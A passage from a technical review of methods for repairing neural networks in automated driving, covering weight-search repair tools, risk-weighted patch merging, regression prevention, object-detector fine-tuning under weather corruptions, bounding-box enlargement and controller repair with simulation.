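The researchers tested fairness by comparing how a network treated two groups of images, either faces of people of different races or pictures with and without colour. On the faces, 3M-DNN widened the gap between the groups by 44%, the worst result in the study, but the gap was very small to begin with and rose only from 0.020 to 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. INNER narrowed the much larger gap on CIFAR10S from 0.319 to 0.293. You and colleagues conclude that most repairs had little effect on fairness.

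### Combining the old and the repaired network

One way to reduce side effects is to keep the old network and combine its predictions with those of the repaired one. You et al. tested five methods of doing this. Soft voting averages the two networks' probabilities. Suppose that for a picture of a pedestrian, the old network assigns a probability of 0.8 to pedestrian and 0.2 to rider, while the repaired one assigns 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the combined label is pedestrian, which prevents a regression.

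Hard voting picks the most frequent label. If there are two networks and they disagree, it takes the label of the more confident one. If there are also only two classes, soft voting always gives the same answer.

The other three methods first estimate how much each network's confidence can be trusted. One adds noise to the image, another switches off random neurons, and both measure how much the output varies. The third uses labelled images to rescale each network's probabilities until they match how often the network is right.

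You et al. tried these methods on five repairs, one for each dataset. They detail one example, in which Apricot repaired a network on the face dataset. There, the combined networks caused fewer regressions, were more robust and treated the groups more equally than the repaired network alone, while accuracy stayed relatively high. They report similar trends for the other four repairs.

Voting can also undo a correction. If the old network classifies a rider as a pedestrian with a probability of 0.9, and the repaired network correctly classifies the rider with a probability of 0.7, pedestrian still has the higher average. Engineers would have to measure the repair rate again for the combined system. The car's computer would also have to run two networks on every frame, and the methods that use noise or switch off neurons would need even more runs. You and colleagues themselves say that voting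 treats only symptoms, because it does not explain why a repair causes side effects.

### An attempt at repair without regressions

The comparison by You and colleagues includes no driving images and no detection or segmentation task. It used the tools' recommended settings where possible, so some methods might have done better with settings chosen for each network. The Fujitsu project by Nakagawa and colleagues is closer to industrial practice because it used a company's own pictures of cars, though not for driving, and tried many settings.

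The project began with a requirement from Fujitsu's customers, many of whom are not IT specialists and may expect an update to a neural network to work like an ordinary software update, without breaking anything. Nakagawa and colleagues distinguish a weaker version of this requirement, that overall accuracy must not fall, from a stricter one, that the network must not become wrong on any image in the group targeted by the repair that it previously got right.

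The researchers divided 10,186 car images into training, validation, repair and test sets, and trained a 28-layer classifier. They then tried three repairs with NeuRecoverLite. The first targeted partly hidden cars, and the second cars seen from the front or back. The third also targeted front and back views, but the researchers had made these views rare in the training data and common in the repair data to imitate a change in conditions after release.

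NeuRecoverLite uses the particle swarm search described above. Half of its particles start from the network's original weights, which makes regressions less likely. Ignoring the losses, each correction adds $1/|F|$ to a candidate's score and each regression subtracts $\alpha/|P|$, as in NeuRecover, where $F$ contains the failures and $P$ a sample of correctly classified images. Nakagawa and colleagues added an optional rule that sets the whole score to zero if the candidate misclassifies even one image in $P$. They tried 66 combinations of settings by hand and ran each ten times.

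| Repair target | Overall accuracy kept? | No regressions in the targeted group? | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden cars | Yes | No | Not comparable, because regressions remained |
| Front and back views | Yes | Yes | Small |
| Front and back views after a change in the data | Yes | Yes | Smaller still |

Hidden cars were probably harder because the hidden part can have any size and position, so the failures have less in common. Ruling out regressions in both the training and the test data left at most one repaired image, and some settings hardly changed the weights.

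A larger $\alpha$ reduced both regressions and corrections, as expected. Less obviously, doubling the sample of correctly classified images from 500 to 1,000 increased the number of regressions. This is because, with $\alpha = 6$, the score's penalty for one regression is 6/500 = 0.012 in the smaller sample but only 6/1,000 = 0.006 in the larger one.

The score also counts every correction equally, so the search favours failures that are easy to fix or that resemble many others. If the rare failures are the dangerous ones, the repair may leave them uncorrected.

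The successful results may be somewhat too favourable because Nakagawa and colleagues appear to have selected the settings with the fewest regressions on the test data. With 66 combinations, some could have avoided regressions on those images by luck. The researchers say that regressions on unknown data are inherently difficult to prevent, but they see value in preventing them on known images.

A requirement that allows a few regressions leaves more room for improvement. *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (2025) describes a way to train a new version that stays similar to the old one. On three sets of small images, this method reduced the average regression rate between versions from 1.53% to 0.69% when the versions differed only in the random starting point of training.

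### Predicting the outcome before the repair

A repair can take days and still fail, so it would help to know beforehand which images it will fix or break. In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues tried to predict this from the original network's outputs. They used Arachne to repair the three most frequent confusions in each of three classifiers (for clothing, everyday pictures and traffic signs). They then recorded which test images each of the nine patches fixed or broke.

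For every image they computed four measures from the unrepaired network:

- the entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes
- the gap between the two highest probabilities
- the probability of the correct label
- the loss.

The last two measures carry the same information, since one is calculated from the other.

Images that the network misclassified with high confidence tended to stay misclassified after the repair. The repair was most likely to introduce errors on images that the network had classified correctly but with low confidence. This second result suggests that voting has a limited ability to prevent new errors, because an old network that was unsure about an image has little influence on the combined label.

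Ishimoto and colleagues trained simple prediction models on these measures. The models were better at predicting which images a repair would break than which it would fix. Given one broken and one unbroken image picked at random, they gave the broken one a higher risk in about 93% of cases. The corresponding figure for fixed and unfixed images was about 77%.

A warning for a single image would be much less reliable in practice than these percentages suggest, because broken images are much rarer than in the test. The test used equal numbers of broken and unbroken images, and 85% of the warnings were right. If a repair breaks 1% of the correctly classified images, only about 5% of the same models' warnings would be right. The warnings could still help engineers choose which images to inspect first or to protect during the repair.

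The training and test images also came from the same nine repairs, so the experiment does not show how well the models would predict the result for a new network. In a larger study, *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues (2025) examined the choice between repair methods, using four methods and ten datasets. Their prediction models selected a method that met the developer's needs in 16 of 24 cases and saved 16.29% of the time on average. A wrong choice in one case in three would matter less if engineers tested every repaired network anyway, but the time saved is modest.

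## How has repair been steered by risk in driving image classifiers?

The comparative tests count every corrected or broken image equally, but a carmaker has to deal first with the errors that can hurt people. The most developed work on prioritizing repairs by risk in driving comes from Japan's Engineerable AI (eAI) project, which also produced the hazard table for pedestrians and motorcycle riders. Fuyuki Ishikawa of the National Institute of Informatics led the project, which the Japan Science and Technology Agency funded from January 2021 to March 2025. Its main repair tool for driving, DistrRep, makes a separate patch for each misperception type, then merges the patches according to risk.

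### Fewer errors or less risk

An invented example shows how risk can change the choice between two patches. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of pedestrians and 20% of trains wrong. Engineers give pedestrian errors a weight of 3 and train errors a weight of 1, and add up the weighted rates:

$$R(M) = \sum_k r_k\, e_k(M),$$

where $r_k$ is the weight of error type $k$ and $e_k(M)$ is its rate in network $M$. The original network scores 3 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.50. Two patches are available:

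| | Pedestrian errors | Train errors | Errors among 100 pedestrians and 100 trains | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 10% | 20% | 30 | 0.50 |
| Patch A | 4% | 24% | 28 | 0.36 |
| Patch B | 11% | 8% | 19 | 0.41 |

Patch B removes more errors than patch A but less risk. A tool that only counts corrections would select B, even though B makes the network slightly worse at recognising pedestrians.

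### One patch for each misperception type

*Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, presented DistrRep in April 2023. They argue that earlier tools for adjusting selected weights perform poorly when correcting several types of misperception at once and ignore differences in risk. The results of Sohn and colleagues support the first criticism, because Arachne did much worse on mixed failures than on a single type of confusion.

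DistrRep therefore divides the problem. Ishikawa and Arcaini (2023), in *深層ニューラルネットワークに対する分散型修正技術 DistrRep* (roughly, "DistrRep, a distributed repair technique for deep neural networks"), describe the procedure:

1. **Split the data.** The engineers supply additional labelled images and a risk metric that combines the error rates of several misperception types. DistrRep runs the images through the network and collects a separate failure set for each type. It keeps the correctly classified images as a further set.
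2. **Localise.** For each failure set, it finds the weights that contribute most to that type of error.
3. **Search.** It looks for better values for those weights. The result is one specialised network per misperception type, for example one that confuses fewer pedestrians with riders and another that confuses fewer trains with buses.
4. **Merge.** Another optimisation combines the specialised networks into one, guided by the risk metric.

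Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary search-based repair, so only the initial division and the final merge are new.

Merging is difficult because two patches may need different values for the same weight. In an invented example, a weight of 0.30 connects a neuron that responds to wheels to the score for "rider". The patch for pedestrians mistaken for riders lowers it to 0.10, and the patch for riders mistaken for pedestrians raises it to 0.50. Averaging the two gives 0.30 again, which undoes both corrections at this weight. An optimiser can instead try different values and measure the risk score for each. If the risk score penalises mistaking a pedestrian for a rider more heavily, the search will tend to favour values near 0.10, unless they cause too many errors of the other type.

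Patches can also interfere when they share no weights. One may lower the rider score through one neuron while the other raises it through a different one. Merging therefore requires testing the combined network, because testing each patch separately does not show how they will work together.

### The driving experiment

Li Calsi and colleagues tested DistrRep on three image classifiers. They cropped individual objects from an existing dataset of driving scenes, so each classifier labelled one object at a time. Partners in the car industry supplied the risk levels. According to the National Institute of Informatics, the evaluation used the prototype benchmark with 12 misperception types.

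The researchers compared DistrRep with four forms of retraining and two forms of Arachne. They retrained on either the additional images alone or those images plus the original training data, in each case with both an ordinary loss and one that gave more weight to risky errors. They ran Arachne in its normal form and with the risk metric as its goal.

Ishikawa and Arcaini report the results for EfficientNetB7, a large image classifier that Google researchers released in 2019. A positive change in the risk metric is an improvement here, unlike in the invented example, where a lower score was better. The brackets show the lowest and highest values.

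| Method | Change in risk metric | Change in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, additional images | +0.33 (−1.09 to 1.20) | +0.13 (−0.44 to 0.25) |
| The same, weighted by risk | +0.17 (−1.14 to 1.36) | −0.05 (−0.22 to 0.16) |
| Retraining, additional and original images | +0.87 (0.28 to 1.37) | +0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) |
| The same, weighted by risk | −0.18 (−1.51 to 0.63) | −0.35 (−1.42 to −0.06) |
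| Arachne | −1.09 (−2.57 to 1.03) | −11.77 (−19.92 to −6.30) |
| Arachne aimed at the risk metric | +1.44 (0.38 to 2.94) | −18.30 (−20.38 to −15.24) |
| DistrRep | +7.57 (6.79 to 8.42) | −5.80 (−7.82 to −4.18) |

DistrRep's lowest gain in the risk metric was more than twice the highest gain of any other method. Retraining on all the images and the version of Arachne designed to improve the metric both raised it slightly, even in the worst case, so Ishikawa and Arcaini overstate the difference when they write that only DistrRep improved it.

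Accounting for risk was evidently not enough by itself. Retraining with the risk-weighted loss did no better on the risk metric than ordinary retraining, possibly because the loss depends on probabilities, so training can lower it without changing any predicted labels. Arachne had the same goal as DistrRep in its second form, but gained only 1.44 and lost 18.30 in accuracy. Treating the misperception types separately therefore probably accounts for much of DistrRep's lead. However, DistrRep also runs a search for every type, so it presumably had more weights to adjust and more computing time. A stricter comparison would give Arachne as many weights to adjust and as much computing time.

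The main drawback is the fall in accuracy. If the figures are percentage points, a fall of 5.80 means 580 more errors in every 10,000 objects. Ishikawa and Arcaini conclude that the tool is useful where safety has priority, since accuracy weights all errors equally. This is a reasonable defence if the additional errors are harmless, such as mistaking a car for a bus that the driving software would treat in much the same way. The risk metric cannot establish that they are harmless, because it counts only the errors it was defined to include. A classifier with ten classes can confuse them in 90 ways, so a list of 12 confusions would leave 78 uncounted. Engineers would have to examine the new errors before accepting such a patch.

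A gain in the combined metric also doesn't show how much each type of error changed. The institute says that controlled repair reduced risk while preserving "many safety requirements", so some requirements may no longer have held. The combined metric therefore needs to be used with separate limits on individual types of error. In the invented example, a limit of 10% on pedestrian errors would exclude patch B.

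Ordinary retraining on all the images was the best choice on this network for an engineer who cannot accept any loss of accuracy. It was the only method that improved both measures even in the worst case, though only slightly.

### Changing when and where the repair happens

DistrRep ranks the suspect weights before the search begins. But the search changes the network, and the weights behind the remaining failures may differ from those behind the failures already fixed. Much of the same team addressed this in *Adaptive Search-based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, 2023), where the search updates its list of suspect weights as the repair proceeds.

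When a weight on the list is replaced, part of the search has to start again, because differential evolution builds new candidates from old ones, and the old ones contain no tested value for the new weight. Frequent revisions could therefore prevent the search from making progress, while rare ones could leave it working on the wrong weights.

*Distributed Repair* assumes that one team has all the failure images. In practice, several carmakers or suppliers may use the same network and see different failures, and privacy law or commercial interests may prevent them from sharing images. Federated learning lets them train a common network anyway. Each company trains a copy on its own data and shares only the changes to the weights. *Federated Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies federated learning to repair.

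Patches from different owners can then make conflicting changes to the same weights, as patches for different misperception types do in DistrRep. But the merge is harder to check, because no owner can test the combined network on everyone's images. A patch that helps a company whose cars drive mainly in snow might cause regressions for a company in a dry region, and only the second company could detect them.

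Most repair tools expect a fully trained network. *More is Not Always Better* (Mancu, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) combined different training times with repair on two real-world datasets and found that repairing a network earlier in training, and not only at the end, can help.

One possible explanation is that networks usually become more confident in both their errors and their correct answers as training continues. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues found that images a network misclassifies with high confidence tend to stay misclassified after repair. A half-trained network may therefore be easier to correct. But further training may undo the patch, since the ordinary loss does not specifically preserve the corrections. The evidence for early repair is also thin, as it comes from a four-page workshop paper. A fair test would compare early repair with training the network to the end and then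 repairing it, because extra training alone can improve results.

### The project's final result

In a December 2023 talk, *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための "Engineerable AI"技術* (roughly, "Engineerable AI techniques for tailoring trustworthy AI to requirements"), Ishikawa (2023) said that DistrRep had lowered the overall risk in a setting where existing methods could hardly make a targeted correction. In the project's closing report, *機械学習を用いたシステムの高品質化・実用化を加速する "Engineerable AI"技術の開発* (roughly, "Development of Engineerable AI techniques to improve the quality and speed up the practical use of machine learning systems"), Ishikawa reports that at least half of 16 indicators, which measure different types of misclassification in driving scenes, improved while the necessary constraints still held.

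Such constraints can stop a repair from trading a dangerous error for several harmless ones. Whether they did so here depends on how strict they were, but the report gives neither the constraints nor the size of the improvements. It does quantify the medical result, a reduction of at least 50% in the rare, atypical lesions that conventional AI had missed in two major cancers.

Improving "at least half" of the indicators is also a low bar by itself. If a change to a network were equally likely to improve or worsen each of the 16 indicators independently, at least eight would improve about 60% of the time. Arbitrary changes to a trained network normally do more harm than good, so the project's result is probably better than this calculation suggests. But the claim's strength comes mainly from the constraints, and up to eight indicators may have stayed the same or got worse within the limits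 those constraints allow.

The conference paper, the talk and the closing report all come from people who worked on the project, so none of them is independent evidence. The Fujitsu study by Nakagawa and colleagues isn't independent either, because Fujitsu took part in the project. The car pictures in that study were also for security use. The comparison by You and colleagues cites the project's repair toolkit but uses no driving images, so it cannot confirm that repair reduced driving risk.

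### Repairing newer image classifiers

EfficientNetB7 is a convolutional network, but many newer image classifiers are vision transformers. In July 2026, Ishimoto, Ishikawa, Arcaini and colleagues published a repair method for vision transformers in *RepTran*. The method concentrates on the transformer's feed-forward networks, which are pairs of fully connected layers repeated throughout the model. In the classifier they tested, each pair expands 768 values to 3,072 and then reduces them to 768.

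RepTran first gives each of the 3,072 neurons in the middle a score $n_i$ between 0 and 1. The score is the product of two measures. One is the difference between how the neuron's output varies, alone and together with the other neurons, on correctly classified images and how it varies on misclassified ones. The other is its average output on the misclassified images. Since RepTran multiplies them, a neuron needs a high value on both to become a suspect. The tool then combines this score with the forward impact and gradient that Arachne uses:

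$$\text{suspicion}(w) = p\,\bigl[\text{impact}(w)\; n_i\bigr] + (1-p)\,\bigl[\text{gradient}(w)\; n_i\bigr],$$

where $n_i$ belongs to the middle neuron that weight $w$ connects to, and the square brackets mean that RepTran rescales the product to lie between 0 and 1. Arachne avoids deciding how much impact is worth how much gradient, whereas here the engineer decides by setting $p$. Differential evolution then searches for new values for the weights with the highest suspicion.

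Ishimoto and colleagues built 18 test cases from two general image collections. Each case targeted one of the most frequent confusions between two classes, failures to recognise one class, or images wrongly assigned to one class. In a car, the second kind would include missed pedestrians, and the third would include objects mistaken for pedestrians, which make the car brake unnecessarily. RepTran repaired 74.7% of the targeted errors on average, compared with 17.1% for Arachne applied to the same parts of the network. It also did better than a version of Arachne that could select as many weights as RepTran. Some test sets contained only eight targeted errors, so one image could change the repair rate by 12.5 percentage points.

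RepTran could in principle perform steps 2 and 3 of DistrRep, producing one transformer patch per misperception type. It repairs one type at a time on general images and uses no risk levels, so its results do not show whether several such patches would still work once merged.

### What the risk weights assume

Adding up weighted error rates assumes that harms can be exchanged at a fixed rate. In the invented example, one percentage point of pedestrian errors counts as much as three points of train errors. If $r$ is the weight of a pedestrian error and a train error keeps the weight 1, patch A has the lower score only if

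$$0.04\,r + 0.24 < 0.11\,r + 0.08, \quad\text{which gives}\quad r > 2.29.$$

With a weight of 2, the tool would choose patch B. The poster by Ishikawa and colleagues lists levels of 5 and 3 for its two hazards. If engineers used these as the weights for pedestrian and train errors, patch A would score 0.92 and patch B 0.79, so the tool would choose B again. Both pairs of weights rank the pedestrian error as more serious, yet they lead to different repairs.

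Risk levels normally express only an order. A hazard at level 3 is worse than one at level 1, but not necessarily three times as bad. ISO 26262 uses letters, which have the advantage of not suggesting such ratios. A tool that computes a single score needs numerical weights, so engineers have to justify the ratios between the weights as well as their order.

Error rates also don't account for how often each situation arises. Suppose a car meets 1,000 pedestrians for every 10 trains. The original network in the example would then make 102 errors on average. Patch A would reduce the total to about 42 and patch B would raise it to about 111, although B removed more errors when pedestrians and trains were equally common. If the weights reflect only the severity of an accident, the score doesn't include this difference. Engineers can include exposure in the weights, but they then need to adjust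 the weights for each operational design domain.

Another assumption is that experts agree on the levels. The project obtained its levels from a group of industrial partners, which is better than having the developers of a repair tool choose them, but other companies might grade the errors differently. A maker of slow delivery vehicles may worry less about needless braking than a maker of motorway assistants, whose cars often have traffic close behind. A patch that lowers risk for one company could therefore raise it for another. The institute planned further demonstrations based on each company's own policies and driving data.

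Engineers can check how much such disagreements matter by recalculating the score with each expert's weights. If the same patch ranks first every time, they do not have to resolve the disagreements. Otherwise, they can see which judgement the choice depends on, such as whether a pedestrian error is more than 2.3 times as serious as a train error.

The experiment also assumes that cut-out objects can represent road scenes. In the poster's example, mistaking a rider for a pedestrian is dangerous because a vehicle is close behind. A picture of the rider alone doesn't show that vehicle, so the risk level can only reflect a typical scene. The score also doesn't account for how far away a person is or whether the classifier fails on the same person for many frames in a row.

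Another approach is to judge a repair by how the whole system behaves. In *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) search for new weights using a specification of the system's behaviour and a set of tests that satisfy or violate it. They repair networks that control a machine, so they do not have to assign a risk to each wrong label. For a camera network, such tests would require complete driving scenes and a simulation of how the car reacts.

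Cutting out the objects also makes the task easier than it is in a car. Someone has found each object before the classifier sees it, so the experiment cannot include a pedestrian whom the perception system fails to detect.

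## Can object detectors and other driving networks be repaired in the same way?

A detector has to find the objects in a camera frame as well as label them, so it can fail in more ways than the eAI project's classifiers. It may miss a pedestrian, report one who isn't there, put the box in the wrong place, or give a correct box the wrong label. Retraining can address all these errors because it needs only images with correct boxes and labels. Methods that search for faulty weights are harder to apply to detectors because they begin by separating the images the network gets right from those it gets wrong.

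### What counts as a wrong image?

A predicted box almost never matches the labelled box exactly. Researchers therefore measure how well the two overlap, using the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}.$$

Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 200 high, but the predicted one is 25 pixels too far to the right. They share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The prediction counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 and as an error at 0.75.

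One image can also contain both successes and failures. If a detector finds four of five pedestrians, a tool like Arachne could put the image in the failure set and then change the weights used to detect the other four. Counting each pedestrian separately avoids this, but when a pedestrian is missed, there is no predicted box from which to trace the error. The detector examines many candidate positions, nearly all of them background, and several could have produced the missing box.

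A filtering step after the network complicates the search further. Detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for one object, and a filter called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it strongly. If two pedestrians walk side by side, the network may find both and the filter may delete one. Changing the weights to make the network find the second pedestrian would then be pointless, because it already has. A patch that raises the score of one box can also cause the filter to delete a correct box that overlaps it.

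Yue (2023), in *An Empirical Study to Repair Deep Object Detectors*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, defines failure for the image as a whole. Yue computes the average precision for a single image, once clean and once with a disturbance such as noise or fog, and counts the image as a failure if the disturbed version scores lower. Detectors with more such failures also had lower average precision on the whole disturbed test set, so the definition agrees with the usual measure.

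This definition suits errors caused by poor image conditions, but it overlooks errors the detector also makes on clean images. If the detector misses a pedestrian in both the clean and degraded versions, that miss does not make the image a failure. A learned confusion between pedestrians and riders would also be overlooked if it were equally common in clear weather.

### Repairing detectors for noise, blur and weather

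Yue applied 15 kinds of disturbance to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object. The disturbances included noise, blur, snow, frost, fog and changes in contrast. All 48 detectors in a preliminary test lost precision under every disturbance. Missed objects generally increased more than any other type of error, and detection worsened most for small objects.

Yue chose seven detectors of four designs to repair and combined each with every disturbance, which gave 105 cases. In each case, Yue used 1,000 failing images for the repair and the remaining failures for the test. The table shows the relative change in average precision, averaged over the cases in which Yue tested each method.

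| Method | What it does | Failing images | Clean images | GPU hours per case | Best method in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on mixed data | Trains on failures and clean images | +49% | −2.9% | 0.33 | 72 cases |
| Fine-tuning on failures | Trains on failures alone | +49% | −6.4% | 0.2 | 5 |
| PMosaic | Joins four training images into one, half of the time | +46% | −4.3% | 1.4 | 0 |
| MixUp | Blends two training images | +29% | −7.1% | 0.33 | 0 |
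| Denoising | Cleans each image before detection | +15% | −6.0% | 0.66 | 21 |
| Recalibrated normalisation | Updates the means and variances stored in the network | +4% | −1.6% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Simplified DeepRepair | Restyles the training images to resemble failures | +1% | −0.6% | 9.6 | 7 |

Yue ranks the methods by the average of their precision on clean and failing images, which determines the last column. The hours for denoising and normalisation are based on the assumption that several detectors share the result.

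The detectors started from low scores, so an average relative gain of 49% is a modest absolute improvement. With mixed data, a RetinaNet detector's average precision on images with Gaussian noise rose from 16.3 to 21.4, still far below the 36.6 it had reached on clean images. Its score on clean images fell to 35.8. The gains also varied widely between disturbances. Mixed data more than doubled precision on failures caused by glass blur but raised it by only about 5% on those caused by brightness changes.

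In 83 of the 105 cases, fine-tuning on failures alone produced a larger gain on failing images than fine-tuning on mixed data. Mixed data was still better overall because it caused less forgetting, with a smaller loss on clean images in all but one case. The difference was greatest for zoom blur on DETR, a transformer-based detector, which lost 41% of its precision on clean images when trained on failures alone, compared with 7% for mixed data. The larger loss would be unacceptable in a car, which uses the same detector in good and bad weather.

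The advantage of mixed data may be somewhat overstated. The training failures are disturbed copies of images from the clean test set, and the mixed data include their clean originals. If those originals stayed in the test set, the detector was partly tested on images it had trained on. Average precision, like accuracy, gives only a net result, so the 2.9% loss on clean images may reflect a larger number of regressions partly offset by improvements.

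The two methods that combine images, PMosaic and MixUp, changed what the detector learned about object size and crowding. PMosaic shrinks objects, so it tended to do better than ordinary fine-tuning on small objects and worse on large ones. For a car, the loss on large objects matters more, because the nearest pedestrians usually look largest. MixUp keeps the objects from both images, which makes the combined image more crowded. Yue had found that the images the detector failed on were already more crowded than average, and suspects that MixUp made the task even harder.

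Denoising worked best for all three kinds of noise, but it did not help with fog or snow. The denoiser processed only about four images per second on a powerful graphics card. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 3.5 metres between images at that rate, so the denoiser would be too slow for driving.

Recalibration was difficult for most of the detectors because their stored means and variances came from a classifier and were never updated during the detector's training. Recalculating these values in the detector made it perform worse on both kinds of image. Yue instead recalibrated the original classifier and copied the new values into the detector, which helped mainly with contrast, pixelation and compression.

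The simplified DeepRepair took about 30 times as many GPU hours as fine-tuning on mixed data. For the RetinaNet detector with Gaussian noise, it raised precision on failures only from 16.3 to 16.9, even though it restyled all 118,287 training images. When Yue added real Gaussian noise to those images instead, precision reached 24.6, higher than with fine-tuning, and precision on clean images barely fell. Training on many altered images therefore works if the alteration is accurate, but the style transfer evidently failed to reproduce the noise. It did better with contrast and fog, where it was sometimes the best method.

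None of these results comes from driving images. Each repair dealt with one artificial disturbance of medium strength, whereas real rain at night combines blur, glare and low contrast. The benchmark is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is a strong baseline for detectors, but it does not reliably show how much fine-tuning would improve a car's detector in bad weather.

### Enlarging the boxes

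Engineers can also correct the detector's output without changing its weights. If a bounding box covers only part of a pedestrian, the planning software may treat the uncovered part as free space. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) proposes enlarging every box by the largest factor that any training image required. In its example, one pedestrian's box must be made 1.9 times as wide and another's 1.2 times as high, so the software applies both factors to every box.

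The largest factor in the training data may be too small for the next pedestrian on the road. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, therefore calculate the worst case. If the IoU is always at least $\alpha$, multiplying the width and height of the predicted box by

$$k = \frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

guarantees that it covers the labelled box.

The worst case, which needs the largest enlargement factor for a given IoU, is a box that has the right height and lines up with one side of the object but stops short of the other. For a car 2 metres wide and an IoU of 0.8, the predicted box is 1.6 metres wide, and its centre is 0.8 metres from the side it lines up with. The far side of the car is 1.2 metres from that centre, so the half-width has to grow from 0.8 to 1.2 metres, a factor of 1.5, which matches the formula.

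The required enlargement grows quickly as the detector gets less accurate. An IoU of 0.9 requires a factor of 1.22, but an IoU of 0.5 requires a factor of 3. A parked car 2 metres wide would then appear 6 metres wide and seem to block the next lane, so the driving software might brake for no reason.

Schuster and colleagues reduce the enlargement by taking into account the safety distance that the planning software already keeps. If it adds a buffer of $X$ metres on each side of a box $W$ metres wide, the remaining factor for the width is

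$$k_{\text{rest}} = k - \frac{2X}{W}.$$

With a buffer of 0.3 metres and a width of 2 metres, the factor in the example falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The same buffer helps less with a wider vehicle, so engineers have to assume a maximum width for each type of object.

Non-maximum suppression can undo such a guarantee. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) points out that this filter may delete the enlarged box that contains the object and keep an overlapping, higher-scoring box that does not. The paper replaces it with non-max-inclusion, a filter that ensures a box containing the whole object remains. It also shows how better training can reduce how much the box must be enlarged. If the sine and cosine of a predicted angle are within 0.1 of the true values, the box has to allow for an error of only 10 degrees instead of 90.

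The proof assumes that the IoU never falls below $\alpha$, which engineers can test only on samples. It also requires $\alpha$ to be above zero. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) notes this restriction and warns that enlargement may not be enough to make a system with a single detection channel safe. If the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, there is no box to enlarge, and missed objects were the errors that increased most in Yue's benchmark. Engineers therefore need to combine enlargement with retraining or a second sensor.

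### Giving near pedestrians more weight

Retraining can concentrate on dangerous misses if the loss depends on who or what the detector misses. A safety-weighted loss has the form

$$L = \sum_j r_j\, \ell_j,$$

where $\ell_j$ is the detector's loss for object $j$ and $r_j$ is larger for objects that are close or vulnerable. Consider a frame with one pedestrian just ahead and nine distant cars, all with the same loss. With equal weights, the pedestrian contributes 10% of the total. With a weight of 10, the share rises to 53%, so training does much more to correct that error.

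Researchers have proposed similar weights for evaluation. Schuster and colleagues cite a measure that accounts for an object's distance from the sensor, and a safety score that includes the time available to react. They object that such measures must still be linked to a particular weakness of the network and a particular use. For example, a pedestrian 30 metres away is urgent for a car at 80 km/h but not for a delivery robot at walking pace.

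A higher penalty for misses also encourages detections of pedestrians at low confidence. Engineers would have to check that false detections, and the needless braking they cause, do not increase too much. The eAI experiment gives another reason for caution, since retraining a driving classifier with a risk-weighted loss reduced risk no more than ordinary retraining did.

### Segmentation, lane keeping and end-to-end driving

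In a segmentation network, every pixel has a correct label, so engineers can tell which pixels are wrong, but they still have to decide when a group of wrong pixels matters. A ragged edge around a parked car may contain as many wrong pixels as a child the network missed. In the agent study described earlier, segmentation networks were easier to repair than detectors, but their faults were artificial deployment faults rather than errors learned in training.

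A lane-keeping network may output a number, such as the car's sideways position, instead of a label. The safety requirement can then define how large an error makes the output wrong. In the highway example by Shahbeigi and colleagues, an estimate would be wrong if it was off by more than 0.66 metres. Engineers can use that limit to collect a failure set for retraining or a search over weights.

End-to-end networks turn camera images directly into steering and speed. More than one output is often correct, because a car can pass an obstacle safely along many paths. A recording of a human driver shows only one of these paths, so a network that takes a different one has not necessarily made an error.

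### Judging a repair by how the car drives

Researchers who repair controllers have the same difficulty, even though their networks are much smaller. An adaptive cruise controller receives the speeds and positions of two cars and sets the acceleration of the one behind. Nobody can label a particular acceleration as right or wrong in isolation, but a simulation shows whether the car kept its distance. Lyu and colleagues, whose tool is called ContrRep, use a requirement whose margin is

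$$\rho = \min_{0 \leq t \leq 50}\ \min\bigl(d(t) - d_{\text{safe}} - 1.4\,v(t),\;\; 30 - v(t)\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the gap to the car ahead, $v$ the speed of the controlled car and $d_{\text{safe}}$ a constant. A negative $\rho$ means that the car broke the rule at some moment. If the constant is 10 metres and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the gap has to be at least 38 metres. A gap of 36 metres would give a margin of −2.

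An earlier tool, AutoRepair, uses a similar rule to create the missing labels. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, describe the procedure:

1. Simulate many drives and pick out those that violate the requirement.
2. Find the period in which the violation occurs.
3. Search for a different control signal, starting no later than the violation, that makes the drive safe with as little change as possible. In a typical case, the car brakes earlier.
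4. Simulate the drive again with the new signal, and repeat until the whole drive is safe.
5. Add the corrected drive to the training data and retrain the controller.

The search in step 3 returns several safe signals, and the researchers tried three rules for choosing one. They tested each retrained controller on 1,000 new simulations. The table shows the share of simulations that met the requirement for cruise control and for an engine's fuel supply.

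| Controller | Before repair | Signal that only just meets the requirement | Signal with the smallest change | Random safe signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that AutoRepair makes controllers safer, but four of the six repairs to cruise control made it less safe. In the worst case, the number of unsafe drives rose from 26 to 240 in 1,000. Every corrected drive in the training data was safe, so the retraining must have caused the problem, and the researchers also name it as a possible cause. They suggest trying other settings and selection rules. Engineers who did so would need to run the final check on new simulations.

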